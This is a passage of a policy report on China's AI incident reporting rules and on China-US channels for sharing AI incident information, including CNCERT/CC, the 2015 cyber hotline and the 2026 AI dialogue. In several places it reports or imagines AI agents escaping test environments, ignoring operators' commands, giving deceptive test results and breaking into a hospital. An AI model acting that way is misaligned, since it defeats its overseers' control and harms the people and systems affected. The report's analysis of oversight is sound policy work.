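An operational error, like the harmful advice in the table, can happen without an attacker. So Chinese authorities can learn about ordinary AI mistakes and warn the public about them. But the published accounts don't identify the victims or explain how CNCERT/CC learned of the cases, which could have come from companies' reports, complaints, security firms or the centre's own monitoring.

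MIIT's vulnerability platform published its own advice a day later, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). It gave users six things to do, such as installing official updates and limiting the agent's permissions, and six to avoid. The full text, on the news site Huanqiu, also describes risks in four settings. In finance, for example, an agent could get out of control and place orders repeatedly if the company had no way to halt it. The platform told users to keep complete logs and, if they saw suspicious behaviour, to disconnect the agent and reset their passwords, but it did not ask them to report what had happened.

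Huanqiu also published a separate warning to industrial companies that OpenClaw might ignore an operator's legitimate commands and issue wrong ones, which could stop a production line, damage equipment or cause an accident. According to the warning, the software had more than 80 known security flaws. On 22 March CNCERT/CC and the Cyberspace Security Association of China released further guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. Many copies of the agent were directly accessible from the public internet, according to Cui (2026), *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*.

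Officials therefore responded within days and gave users practical advice, but researchers received almost nothing that would let them check how often the agent failed or which precautions would have helped. OpenClaw may also have been an easy subject for public warnings because many of its flaws were already public and officials could discuss them without exposing a Chinese developer.

### Near misses, thresholds and trust

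Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, to see which designs might suit AI. They counted China and the European Union as the only two jurisdictions that had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. They included China because its providers must report illegal content and give users a way to report problems. This standard is generous, because only one of the four failures in the table could fall under the rule on illegal content.

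By Wei and Heim's criteria, China's biggest weakness is its coverage of near misses. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI failures follow a similar pattern, a system that collects only serious cases will miss most of the chances to learn. The Chinese rules cover unexploited software flaws and serious cybersecurity incidents but leave out most of what lies between the two.

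Wei and Heim also recommend clear thresholds for mandatory reports, because companies take advantage of vague ones. American carmakers, for example, denied to regulators that their cars had safety defects, and one later recalled cars for the fault it had denied. The numerical conditions in the 2025 Measures make this harder, but the content rules still give companies a lot of room, because each company decides whether a dangerous answer was illegal or only inaccurate.

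The Chinese rules have a gap for AI failures that leave networks and data intact. Some American states had a comparable gap. They did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, and companies then did not report it even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this gap.

Mandatory reports rarely cover near misses, so Wei and Heim suggest voluntary channels as well. China has one for cybersecurity, the 12387 hotline, which anyone can call. But a regulator runs it, and a company that reports its own mistake could face a penalty. The United States avoids this problem in aviation by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect the reports. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. People have submitted more than two million reports since 1975.

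This model doesn't work everywhere. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and dislike sharing technical details. China would also have trouble finding a suitable host. CNCERT/CC is too close to the CAC, and the universities in CnAISDA, though more independent, have no system for receiving reports.

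Confidentiality in China mostly protects companies from leaks rather than punishment, and the leniency in the 2025 Measures only partly makes up for this. China's incident reports are supposed to serve both learning and punishment, but Wei and Heim found that few systems combine these goals, because each needs a different design.

The last criterion is what happens after a report. China has some of the necessary parts. Companies must write a review of serious cybersecurity incidents, although other developers who could learn from these reviews may never see them. The OpenClaw guidelines show that officials can quickly turn cases into advice. The list of filed models also helps. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, notes that investigators often can't tell which AI system was involved in an incident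 or where else people use it. For a filed chatbot, the CAC can quickly establish at least which system was involved.

Wei and Heim warn that lessons from American industries may not apply in other countries. American rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents are also fragmented, with at least 45 separate requirements spread across 22 federal agencies.

### What officials learn informally

Chinese officials may know more than the published rules require companies to report. Regulators meet companies often, and a developer that depends on the CAC's approval has good reason to answer their questions even when no law requires it. Provincial offices guide companies through the filing process, and police can inspect company networks. MIIT's platform prepared its OpenClaw advice with agent providers and security companies, which presumably described problems they had seen.

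This is a strong reason not to read the table as a list of what Chinese officials know. They would very likely hear about harmful advice from a popular assistant through complaints, social media or a phone call to the company. They might also hear about an escaped agent at a large developer such as Alibaba, especially if the developer feared the story would become public.

Informal contact helps much less with the other two failures. A developer can't tell officials about a conversation on a stranger's computer abroad. It could tell them about a deceptive test result, but only if officials knew enough to ask or an employee volunteered information that might delay the product. Close relationships probably help most with the biggest companies. A small developer with a capable model may rarely speak to anyone above the provincial office.

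Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid seeking out reports that could make them look bad, and Chinese officials may do the same. For example, a provincial office that tested a chatbot and forwarded its filing to the CAC would have some reason to treat a later failure as a minor technical problem.

Information from a meeting is also harder to use later. The 2025 Measures specify what an incident report must contain, so officials can compare one report with another. A conversation with an engineer has no set format. If three developers each told a different office that their agents had escaped from tests, officials might not see the pattern.

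## China's channels for exchanging incident information with other governments

Chinese engineers exchange information about cyberattacks with foreign counterparts every day, mostly through CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre. No similar routine exists for AI failures. The channel that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026 could provide one, but by early December neither government had announced that it was open.

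### Technical contacts between response centres

CNCERT/CC belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association of teams from governments, companies and universities. It was a founding member of APCERT, the Asia-Pacific group formed in 2003. By its own count, it has more than 200 partner organisations in about 80 countries and territories. It has had a memorandum with the Japanese and South Korean centres since 2011.

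Most exchanges are small. Suppose a Japanese bank finds a fake copy of its website on a server in Shenzhen. The Japanese centre sends CNCERT/CC the web address, the server's IP address and the time it saw the page. CNCERT/CC then asks the hosting company to take the page down, and diplomats don't need to be involved. CNCERT/CC's figures for one week of April 2025 average between four and five cross-border incidents a day.

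Response teams also exchange samples of malicious software, lists of infected computers and warnings about security flaws. Many use FIRST's Traffic Light Protocol, which labels messages by how widely they may be shared. Only the people addressed may read a message marked red, but they may share one marked green within their professional community. APCERT holds a yearly drill in which its members respond to a simulated attack, which also tests whether each team answers its messages.

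Membership of these bodies does not oblige CNCERT/CC to tell anyone about an incident. Politics can also limit the exchange of information. In 2019 FIRST suspended Huawei because of American export restrictions, although Huawei's security team handled flaws in equipment used worldwide.

The bigger difficulty for AI incidents is that these exchanges deal with servers and software. If an agent running in China broke into a Japanese hospital, CNCERT/CC could help get the server disconnected. Unless someone asked, however, the Japanese centre would still not know which model the agent used, what instructions it had, or whether other copies might do the same.

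### The 2015 cyber agreement and its hotline

China and the United States set up an incident hotline under a cybersecurity agreement that Xi Jinping and Barack Obama reached in Washington in September 2015. A few months earlier, the US government had disclosed that hackers had stolen the personnel records of millions of its employees, and American officials were considering sanctions on Chinese companies.

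The best-known promise was that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to help its own companies. The two sides also promised to answer each other's requests for information and for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity, and to report back on their investigations. Ministers from both sides would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side was responding.

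Officials were to use the hotline when a problem came up in handling one of these requests, for example if one side thought the other was ignoring it. The hotline was therefore mainly a way to complain to someone more senior, rather than to give the first warning of an attack.

The arrangement worked much as planned for about a year. The two governments held the dialogue in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. China's minister of public security led the Chinese side, and the US attorney general and secretary of homeland security led the American side. Officials wrote guidelines for requests, held an exercise based on an invented incident, and opened the hotline in 2016. There is no well-documented case of either side using the hotline in a serious crisis, so it's hard to know whether it would have helped.

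The agreement's effect on hacking is also disputed. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Changes within China, such as Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, may explain part of the decline.

The first Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a new one on law enforcement and cybersecurity. It met once, in October 2017, and both sides promised to keep using the hotline. The trade war began in 2018. Late that year, American officials accused China of breaking the promise on trade secrets, and prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking for the Ministry of State Security. Neither government formally ended the 2015 agreement, but the meetings stopped, and nobody was left to check whether requests received answers.

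### AI talks from Geneva to Beijing

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with a Foreign Ministry official leading the Chinese delegation. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A second round of AI talks never took place, and the dialogue stalled after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

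Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 restarted US-China talks on AI. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Neither side published an agenda. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on "guardrails".

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC in May that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Fudan University points out that this steers the talks away from military rivalry and towards a threat that both governments can admit to sharing. The protocol he described dealt with access to models and did not yet include a way to report accidents.

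Bessent's role is unusual because the Treasury does not normally deal with AI safety. Fudan University attributes it partly to David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, leaving his government post in March. The trade negotiators were also already meeting regularly, so it was easy to add AI to their agenda.

### Early warning and the Washington summit

Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads the trade talks, in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi arrived in Washington (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges on AI as candid, in-depth and constructive. According to China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), these were the first AI talks under the economic and trade consultation mechanism.

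Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that US and Chinese officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and alerting each other to potential threats. Bessent afterwards described an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents. He mentions both out-of-control agents and non-state actors in Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face intrusion in July. The intrusion may have helped widen the talks from stolen models to accidents.

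Xi and Trump held their formal talks at the White House on 24 September. Xi proposed that the two sides continue the AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). He Lifeng and Foreign Minister Wang Yi attended.

Each government then published its own list of results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) came out late on 25 September in Washington, and the State Council's version followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

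| Point | White House | State Council, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | Communication about "SI incidents" | Communication about "AI incidents" |
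| Status of the channel | Agreed, still to be established | Agreed, still to be established |

The American text uses "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House as saying that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text keeps the ordinary word for AI. Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a system far more capable than any human. The White House almost certainly did not mean this, but an official who read the American text that way could conclude that the channel covers no system in use today.

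The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), calls the channel a *goutong qudao*, or "communication channel". It doesn't use *tongbao*, the more specific word in Chinese regulations for notifying another body of an event. The two governments therefore agreed on a way to talk about an incident, but neither text commits them to doing so.

Xinhua also reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. They might use that channel to discuss an accident with an AI-controlled weapon, though neither announcement links the memorandum to such accidents.

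### What happened in November

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an early October commentary from a Chinese state-media account, cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. This person said that time had been very short in September, so China and the United States planned to take up specific questions in November.

The signs beforehand were mixed. On 6 November Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke with He Lifeng by video. The Chinese summary, in CCTV News' *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026), covers only trade and includes a complaint about new American restrictions. Four days later Bessent said in a New York speech that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods of testing models and to have a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US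 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His remarks in *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, suggest that the channel was still being set up at that point.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The two sides were still divided over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

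Only BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Neither government has confirmed this, and such an agreement would normally appear in the official summaries.

The leaders discussed AI in November, but there is no public confirmation that the promised separate exchange between officials took place. Nobody has announced its date, participants or heads of delegation. A Caixin article of 24 November by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still has a photo caption describing the next dialogue as set for November. This is weak evidence that the dialogue had not yet happened, because captions are easily left out of date. Officials may also have met quietly in Shenzhen, or Washington may regard the summit itself as the exchange.

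There is no sign yet that the channel works. Governments don't always announce when such channels start working, but both governments had publicised the agreement, and a working hotline would have been an easy success to show in Shenzhen. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Florida in December, which Xi has said he intends to attend.

### What the two governments have not defined

Berkowitz noted on the day of the announcement that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian lists more detailed questions: which events the two sides must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one side stays silent. The two governments would also have to agree on what makes a risk "major" and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control.

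The answers would determine whether the channel covered events that have already happened. The Hugging Face intrusion was serious, but both companies were American. It's unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about it, even though Chinese developers could face the same problem with their own agents. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a test environment in Britain, nobody was hurt, so it would count only if the channel included near misses. A criminal's use of a model to attack American and Chinese banks would fit Bessent's original concern about non-state actors better than either case.

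Whether governments are required to notify each other matters at least as much. The International Health Regulations, for example, require countries to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international health emergency. If a government delays, others can point out that it has broken a rule. Neither text from September contains a similar requirement for AI. Chinese law sets deadlines for companies and agencies to report incidents domestically, but it sets none for notifying the US government.

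An obligation to report also has drawbacks. A government that had to report every serious failure might define "serious" very narrowly, or avoid looking closely at its own companies. With a voluntary channel, officials could pass on a tentative warning without admitting fault. Yuyuan Tantian nevertheless argues for binding requirements, saying that without notifications nobody collects the cases needed to see how the risks are changing. This is a good argument for regular reports of smaller failures, but it matters less in an emergency, when the two sides mainly need to reach each other quickly.

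Even when a channel exists, officials may not answer. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two sides already had a telephone link. A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way during a dispute, particularly if answering looked like an admission of guilt.

### Who could answer in Beijing

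Neither government has named a contact point. Five Chinese bodies are plausible candidates, each with a different weakness:

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Receives incident reports and can demand information from AI companies | Its priorities include censorship and protecting state secrets |
| CNCERT/CC | Has engineers and daily contact with foreign teams | Cannot make political decisions or compel companies |
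| Foreign Ministry | Has authority to speak to other governments and led the 2024 talks | Has little technical information of its own |
| Economic negotiators | Already discuss AI with Bessent and can reach top leaders | Trade disputes could interrupt contact |
| CnAISDA | Has respected experts whom foreign institutes know | Has no power to obtain companies' data |

The Ministry of Public Security is a sixth possibility, because it led the Chinese side of the 2015 arrangement and receives reports from operators of critical infrastructure. But a police channel suits crimes better than accidents, and no public statement on the AI channel mentions the ministry.

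Suppose an AI agent belonging to the Guangzhou chatbot company breaks into a hospital in Ohio at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, Beijing time. The hospital tells American officials, who trace the attack to a server in Guangdong. The Chinese authorities may not have received a report, so the American message could be the first they hear of it.

He Lifeng's staff have access to the leadership, but if the message went to them, they would have to ask the CAC, which would ask its Guangdong office, which would have to wake someone at the company. If it went to CNCERT/CC, engineers could start looking for the server at once and ask the hosting company for help. However, they could not decide by themselves whether to tell Washington that a Chinese company's agent was responsible.

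Having two contacts would deal with most of this. CNCERT/CC could handle the technical facts around the clock, while the Foreign Ministry or the economic negotiators made the political decisions. The CAC would still have to give both of them information from the companies. Chinese officials have not publicly proposed this division, but it would require no new agency.

American officials might object to sharing incident information with CNCERT/CC. Cary and Del Rosso's research on its links with the Ministry of State Security suggests that details of a weakness in American systems could reach Chinese hackers. Washington could limit the danger by sending only what CNCERT/CC needs to stop the incident, such as the address of a server. Washington also has to choose which agency would handle the exchange on its side, since the Treasury leads the talks but has no team for investigating rogue AI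 agents.

For now, the economic negotiators are the most likely political contact because they have done the work so far. Relying on them also makes the channel vulnerable. Trade can easily fill the agenda, as it did in He Lifeng's call with Bessent on 6 November, and the 2015 hotline faded as relations over trade and hacking worsened. CnAISDA is the least likely to run an official channel, but its experts could help with the slower work of agreeing on definitions and comparing tests.

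### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN

Beijing prefers to discuss AI in larger groups, where developing countries have more of a voice. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to place AI governance in a wider framework and to let more countries be heard. China's main proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. China intends to base the organization in Shanghai.

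China published an action plan on global AI governance on the same day. The plan covers infrastructure, data and standards, and also calls for countries to share information on AI safety risks and threats and to develop emergency response mechanisms. This is one of the clearest signs that Beijing accepts in principle that countries should exchange such information. But the plan contains no reporting form, threshold or deadline, and it does not make the new organisation responsible for receiving reports. Chinese officials have mostly presented the organisation as a way to help countries develop AI and to coordinate rules.

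The Shanghai-based AI organisation could eventually keep a shared collection of incidents, which would be most useful to countries without their own testing institute. It would be a poor substitute for direct contact between the Chinese and US governments, because urgent warnings would have to pass through a third party and the United States has little interest in the organisation. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

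The UN's newest AI bodies are a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises research on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others exchange views. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel could use incident data that countries have already published, but neither body has a duty to receive confidential reports or the means to respond to an emergency.

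The UN's global directory of cybersecurity contacts is closer to what an AI channel needs. Since May 2024, each participating country has been able to name a diplomatic and a technical contact for serious cyber incidents. UN staff send test messages to check that the contacts reply. The directory does not oblige anyone to report an incident, and it was not designed for AI. But China and the United States could copy its paired contacts and regular tests before they agree on what an AI incident is.

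## What Beijing could share and what it would withhold

Chinese officials could tell another government a good deal about AI incidents without a change in the law. But the information easiest to share is already public, and the details most useful to foreign engineers often expose a Chinese network or company. No Chinese agency has published a list of what it would share, so the last three columns of this table are estimates.

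| Information | Who holds it | Usefulness abroad | What it would reveal | Ease of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public filing entries | The CAC, on its website | Low: they show which company is behind a service | Nothing new | Already public |
| Confidential self-assessments | The company, the provincial cyberspace office and the CAC | Medium: they cover training data and test results | Trade secrets and lists of censored keywords | Hard, except as a summary |
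| Incident reports with attack details | The victim, the cyberspace authorities and sometimes the police | High: other targets could block the same attack | Weak points in Chinese networks | Hard in full, easier in part |
| Incident statistics | The CAC and CNCERT/CC | Medium: they show trends | How often Chinese networks fail | Fairly easy |
| Undisclosed software flaws | The supplier, MIIT, CNCERT/CC and the police | Very high until the supplier fixes them | Which flaws Chinese agencies know about | Very hard, except through the supplier |
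| Results of model tests | Developers and institutes such as CAICT | High: other developers can look for the same behaviour | Weaknesses of particular Chinese models | Easy for open-weight models, hard for unreleased ones |
| Incident definitions and grades | The CAC, MIIT and TC260 | Medium: governments can compare cases | Nothing new | Already public |
| Urgent warnings | Whoever hears first, often a provincial office or CNCERT/CC | Very high for a few hours or days | That a Chinese model or network has failed | Legally possible, politically hard |

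The self-assessments would be less useful than they look, because much of the testing is for content that only Chinese regulators ban. The records of training data could help more. If researchers found that an attacker had hidden a backdoor in a popular open dataset, the CAC could search its filings for models trained on that dataset and give foreign governments the names of the open-weight ones without sharing the filings.

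Officials could also share only part of an incident report. They could withhold the affected system's name and vulnerabilities but send a foreign response team the attacker's server addresses and a sample of the malicious software. CNCERT/CC already exchanges such details about ordinary attacks.

A quarterly count of incidents by grade and cause would not identify any victim. But the CAC could not reliably tell how many involved AI, because companies don't have to state this in their reports. It would first have to add a question about AI to the reporting form.

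Test results are already reaching foreign readers. In July 2026 Beijing-based Concordia AI launched a new version of a platform that monitors the risks of advanced models. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in August that the risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May Concordia had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. So a Chinese organisation can publish unflattering findings about AI models, at least when outsiders can also use those models.

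### State secrets and work secrets

The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which the National People's Congress Standing Committee revised in 2024, is the broadest limit on what Beijing could share. Article 2 defines a state secret as a matter that affects national security or interests and that an agency has formally restricted to certain people for a certain time. Article 13 lists the fields that such secrets fall under, including defence, science and technology, and criminal investigations. A report on a break-in at an arms manufacturer would almost certainly be a state secret, while a report on customer records stolen from a chatbot company usually would not.

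Article 36 requires agencies to protect data that become secret only when combined, which could affect statistics. An annual total of power station outages reveals little, but a table of outages by province, cause and type of equipment could help someone plan an attack.

Article 64 covers "work secrets", meaning information that agencies produce or obtain in their duties that is not a state secret but would do some harm if disclosed. Almost any unpublished incident report fits this description, so a cautious official has a legal reason to refuse nearly every request.

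Article 37 of the same law allows agencies to provide state secrets abroad if they follow the relevant state rules, and an official can avoid that procedure by leaving out the secret parts. In an emergency, the difficulty would be finding someone senior enough to decide. The CAC and the secrecy authorities could solve this by agreeing beforehand on a short list of facts that a duty officer may send without asking for approval.

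### Data that companies hold

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars companies and individuals from giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. The fine can reach 5 million yuan (about US$700,000) if the consequences are serious. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains the same ban for personal information.

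These bans do not prevent the Chinese government from answering a request itself, either under a treaty or agreement or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. China and the United States signed a treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases in 2000, but such assistance is far too slow for an agent spreading from server to server. The two governments could write a faster procedure into the rules of the AI incident channel.

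It also matters which American agency asks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and, unlike the FBI, is not a law enforcement body, so Article 36 would not obviously stop the Guangzhou chatbot company from answering its technical questions. A careful company would still check with the CAC first.

Article 31 of the Data Security Law and Article 39 of the revised Cybersecurity Law also restrict exports of important data, whoever the recipient is. Such exports normally need a security assessment by the CAC. Under rules the CAC issued in March 2024, a company does not have to treat its data as important unless the authorities have told the company, or announced publicly, that the data is important.

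Most warnings about AI would not need to include personal information. When one does, Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets a company send that information abroad if it meets one of several conditions, such as passing a security assessment or signing a standard contract with the recipient. The March 2024 rules waive these conditions in an emergency if the transfer is necessary to protect someone's life, health or property. For instance, if a Chinese company's AI agent had changed prescriptions at a foreign hospital, the company could send the hospital a list of the affected patients.

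The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, is harder for an individual engineer to judge. Article 4 counts as espionage the illegal provision of state secrets, intelligence or other "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, if the person acts together with a foreign organisation or individual. The law does not define the last category. An engineer who tells a friend at an American laboratory how an agent escaped probably hasn't committed espionage, but can't be certain. An official notice avoids this problem because the sender is authorised to provide the information, so the law is a bigger obstacle to informal contact between companies than to an exchange between governments.

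### The AI export controls of October 2026

Export rules could also restrict some transfers of AI technology. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. These technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November.

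Exporters need permission to export a restricted technology and cannot obtain a licence for a prohibited one. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists two more proposed bans, on the core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data, and on agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The draft would restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

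Exporters must already register before they send any of the listed technologies abroad, stating the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. This requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. It applies when someone transfers ownership to a foreign party, licenses the technology for use abroad or lets a foreign party take control of the technology's owner. The Ministry of Commerce can add other cases.

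A warning about an accident fits none of these descriptions. Chinese law defines technology exports as transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a list of server addresses is not a technology in this sense. But if American officials asked for a working copy of an escaped agent to study, and the agent contained a tool for writing malicious code, Chinese officials could treat the transfer as a prohibited export.

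Foreign safety testers would keep most of the access they have now. The controls would not cover foreign users' access to a restricted model through an API or an app. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also notes this for APIs. Technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers, is exempt too. But a testing institute that wanted to run a closed model on its own computers could need a Chinese export licence, because installing a restricted model abroad counts as an export.

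Several exceptions would make cooperation easier. According to a spokesperson for the State Council's commerce ministry, exporters would get automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get more help sharing technology. The spokesperson also said China wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. Engineers from both countries could therefore use a standards body to write a shared definition of an AI incident, with little interference from the new rules.

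The controls could still make companies more secretive than the text requires. In July, officials discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary AI model technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). The October announcement creates no such offence, but company lawyers who remember the discussion may advise engineers to tell foreigners nothing about how a model failed.

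### Reasons to keep quiet

If Beijing confirmed that a Chinese AI agent had broken into a foreign hospital, other governments could cite the case to justify banning Chinese models, and the company that made the agent could lose customers. The officials who had approved the company's products might also have to explain themselves. The company and the officials would be tempted to wait and see whether anyone traced the attack to China.

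A warning could also show an opponent where to attack. If CNCERT/CC said that an AI agent had entered a Chinese bank through a certain brand of firewall, American intelligence could look for the same firewall elsewhere in China. Washington has the same worry about sharing warnings with CNCERT/CC, given its links with Chinese intelligence.

Both governments also publish evidence against each other. On 19 October 2025, CNCERT/CC released a technical report blaming the US National Security Agency (NSA) for an attack on the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. According to the report, the NSA exploited a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service from March 2022 to spy on more than ten of the centre's employees, used stolen login details to enter its computers from April 2023, and later used 42 hacking tools against its internal systems. The Ministry of State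 Security publicised the accusation the same day.

The time centre case shows that secrecy law does not stop Chinese officials from releasing detailed evidence about a sensitive victim when they want to. CNCERT/CC described how individual tools worked and communicated, which could help defenders in other countries. But the report came out more than three years after the first alleged intrusion, so it had little use as a warning. Outsiders also cannot use it to confirm that the NSA was responsible.

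The United States has done the same to China. In May 2023 American agencies and their allies published a description of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they said worked for the Chinese state and had entered American infrastructure. Officials on either side who send technical details through the AI incident channel risk seeing them used later in a public accusation. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing not to use a notice as evidence against its sender, although neither could enforce the promise.

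Mutual suspicion also makes early notices more valuable. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, says Chinese leaders are unusually inclined to plan for the worst case. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Washington gave no explanation, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for an attack.

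### What observers expect from the channel

Bessent's hopes for mutual alerts and shared testing methods have some support among specialists. Emily Otto argues that the two countries define safety differently but share an interest in keeping control of AI, in a short comment for the Center for European Policy Analysis collection *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026). AI Safety in China reported that Chinese experts were "cautiously optimistic" when the two presidents agreed to the dialogue in May (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

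The optimists have good reason to think the two countries could compare definitions. China has already published its four incident grades and TC260's types of AI incident, so American officials could compare these with their own categories before the next meeting. Experts outside government could also do some of this work. In *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, Ruwitch (2026) describes an informal network of talks between American and Chinese specialists at universities and think tanks.

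Early warning is more doubtful. Beijing could pass on news of a major data leak or outage the same day. It can also promise to warn Washington about AI agents that escape from tests, but it can keep that promise only if Chinese companies choose to report the escapes.

Other observers expect a channel to carry very little information. Kevin Allison, another contributor to the same collection, predicted before the September summit that the two sides would at best agree on a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks. He thinks Beijing's main concern is protecting the Party. His colleague Elly Rostoum thinks neither side much wants to cooperate and considers the hacking agreement of the mid-2010s practically defunct. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined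 with maximum pressure through export controls.

Past talks give the sceptics good evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in Geneva in 2024 the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, adds in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues.

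Allison's point about the Party fits the model filings, in which political content takes up much of the testing. It fits the incident grades less well, because these are based mostly on people affected, money lost and minutes of disruption, which American officials would also want to know. If Beijing reported nothing through the channel after a large cyberattack on Chinese infrastructure, that would probably be a political decision, since the CAC would have the facts. The CAC might have no information about deceptive or escaping models, however, so silence about them could have a different cause.

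Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment takes a position between the two camps. He told ChinaTalk in May that he had very low expectations of a hotline for each side to call as soon as something goes wrong. He would rather have experts discuss how to test models for dangerous abilities. He thinks Chinese developers do far less of this testing than American ones, partly because they already put so much effort into complying with government rules.

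Sheehan's proposal suits what China has to offer better than a hotline does. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have test results on attack code, deception and dangerous biology, and they can discuss how they got those results without using anyone's incident reports. The main danger, as Sheehan acknowledges, is that a method for measuring a dangerous ability can also help someone build it. He therefore suggests that the two sides share only fairly general information, which would let them compare what each country tests for but not repeat each other's tests.

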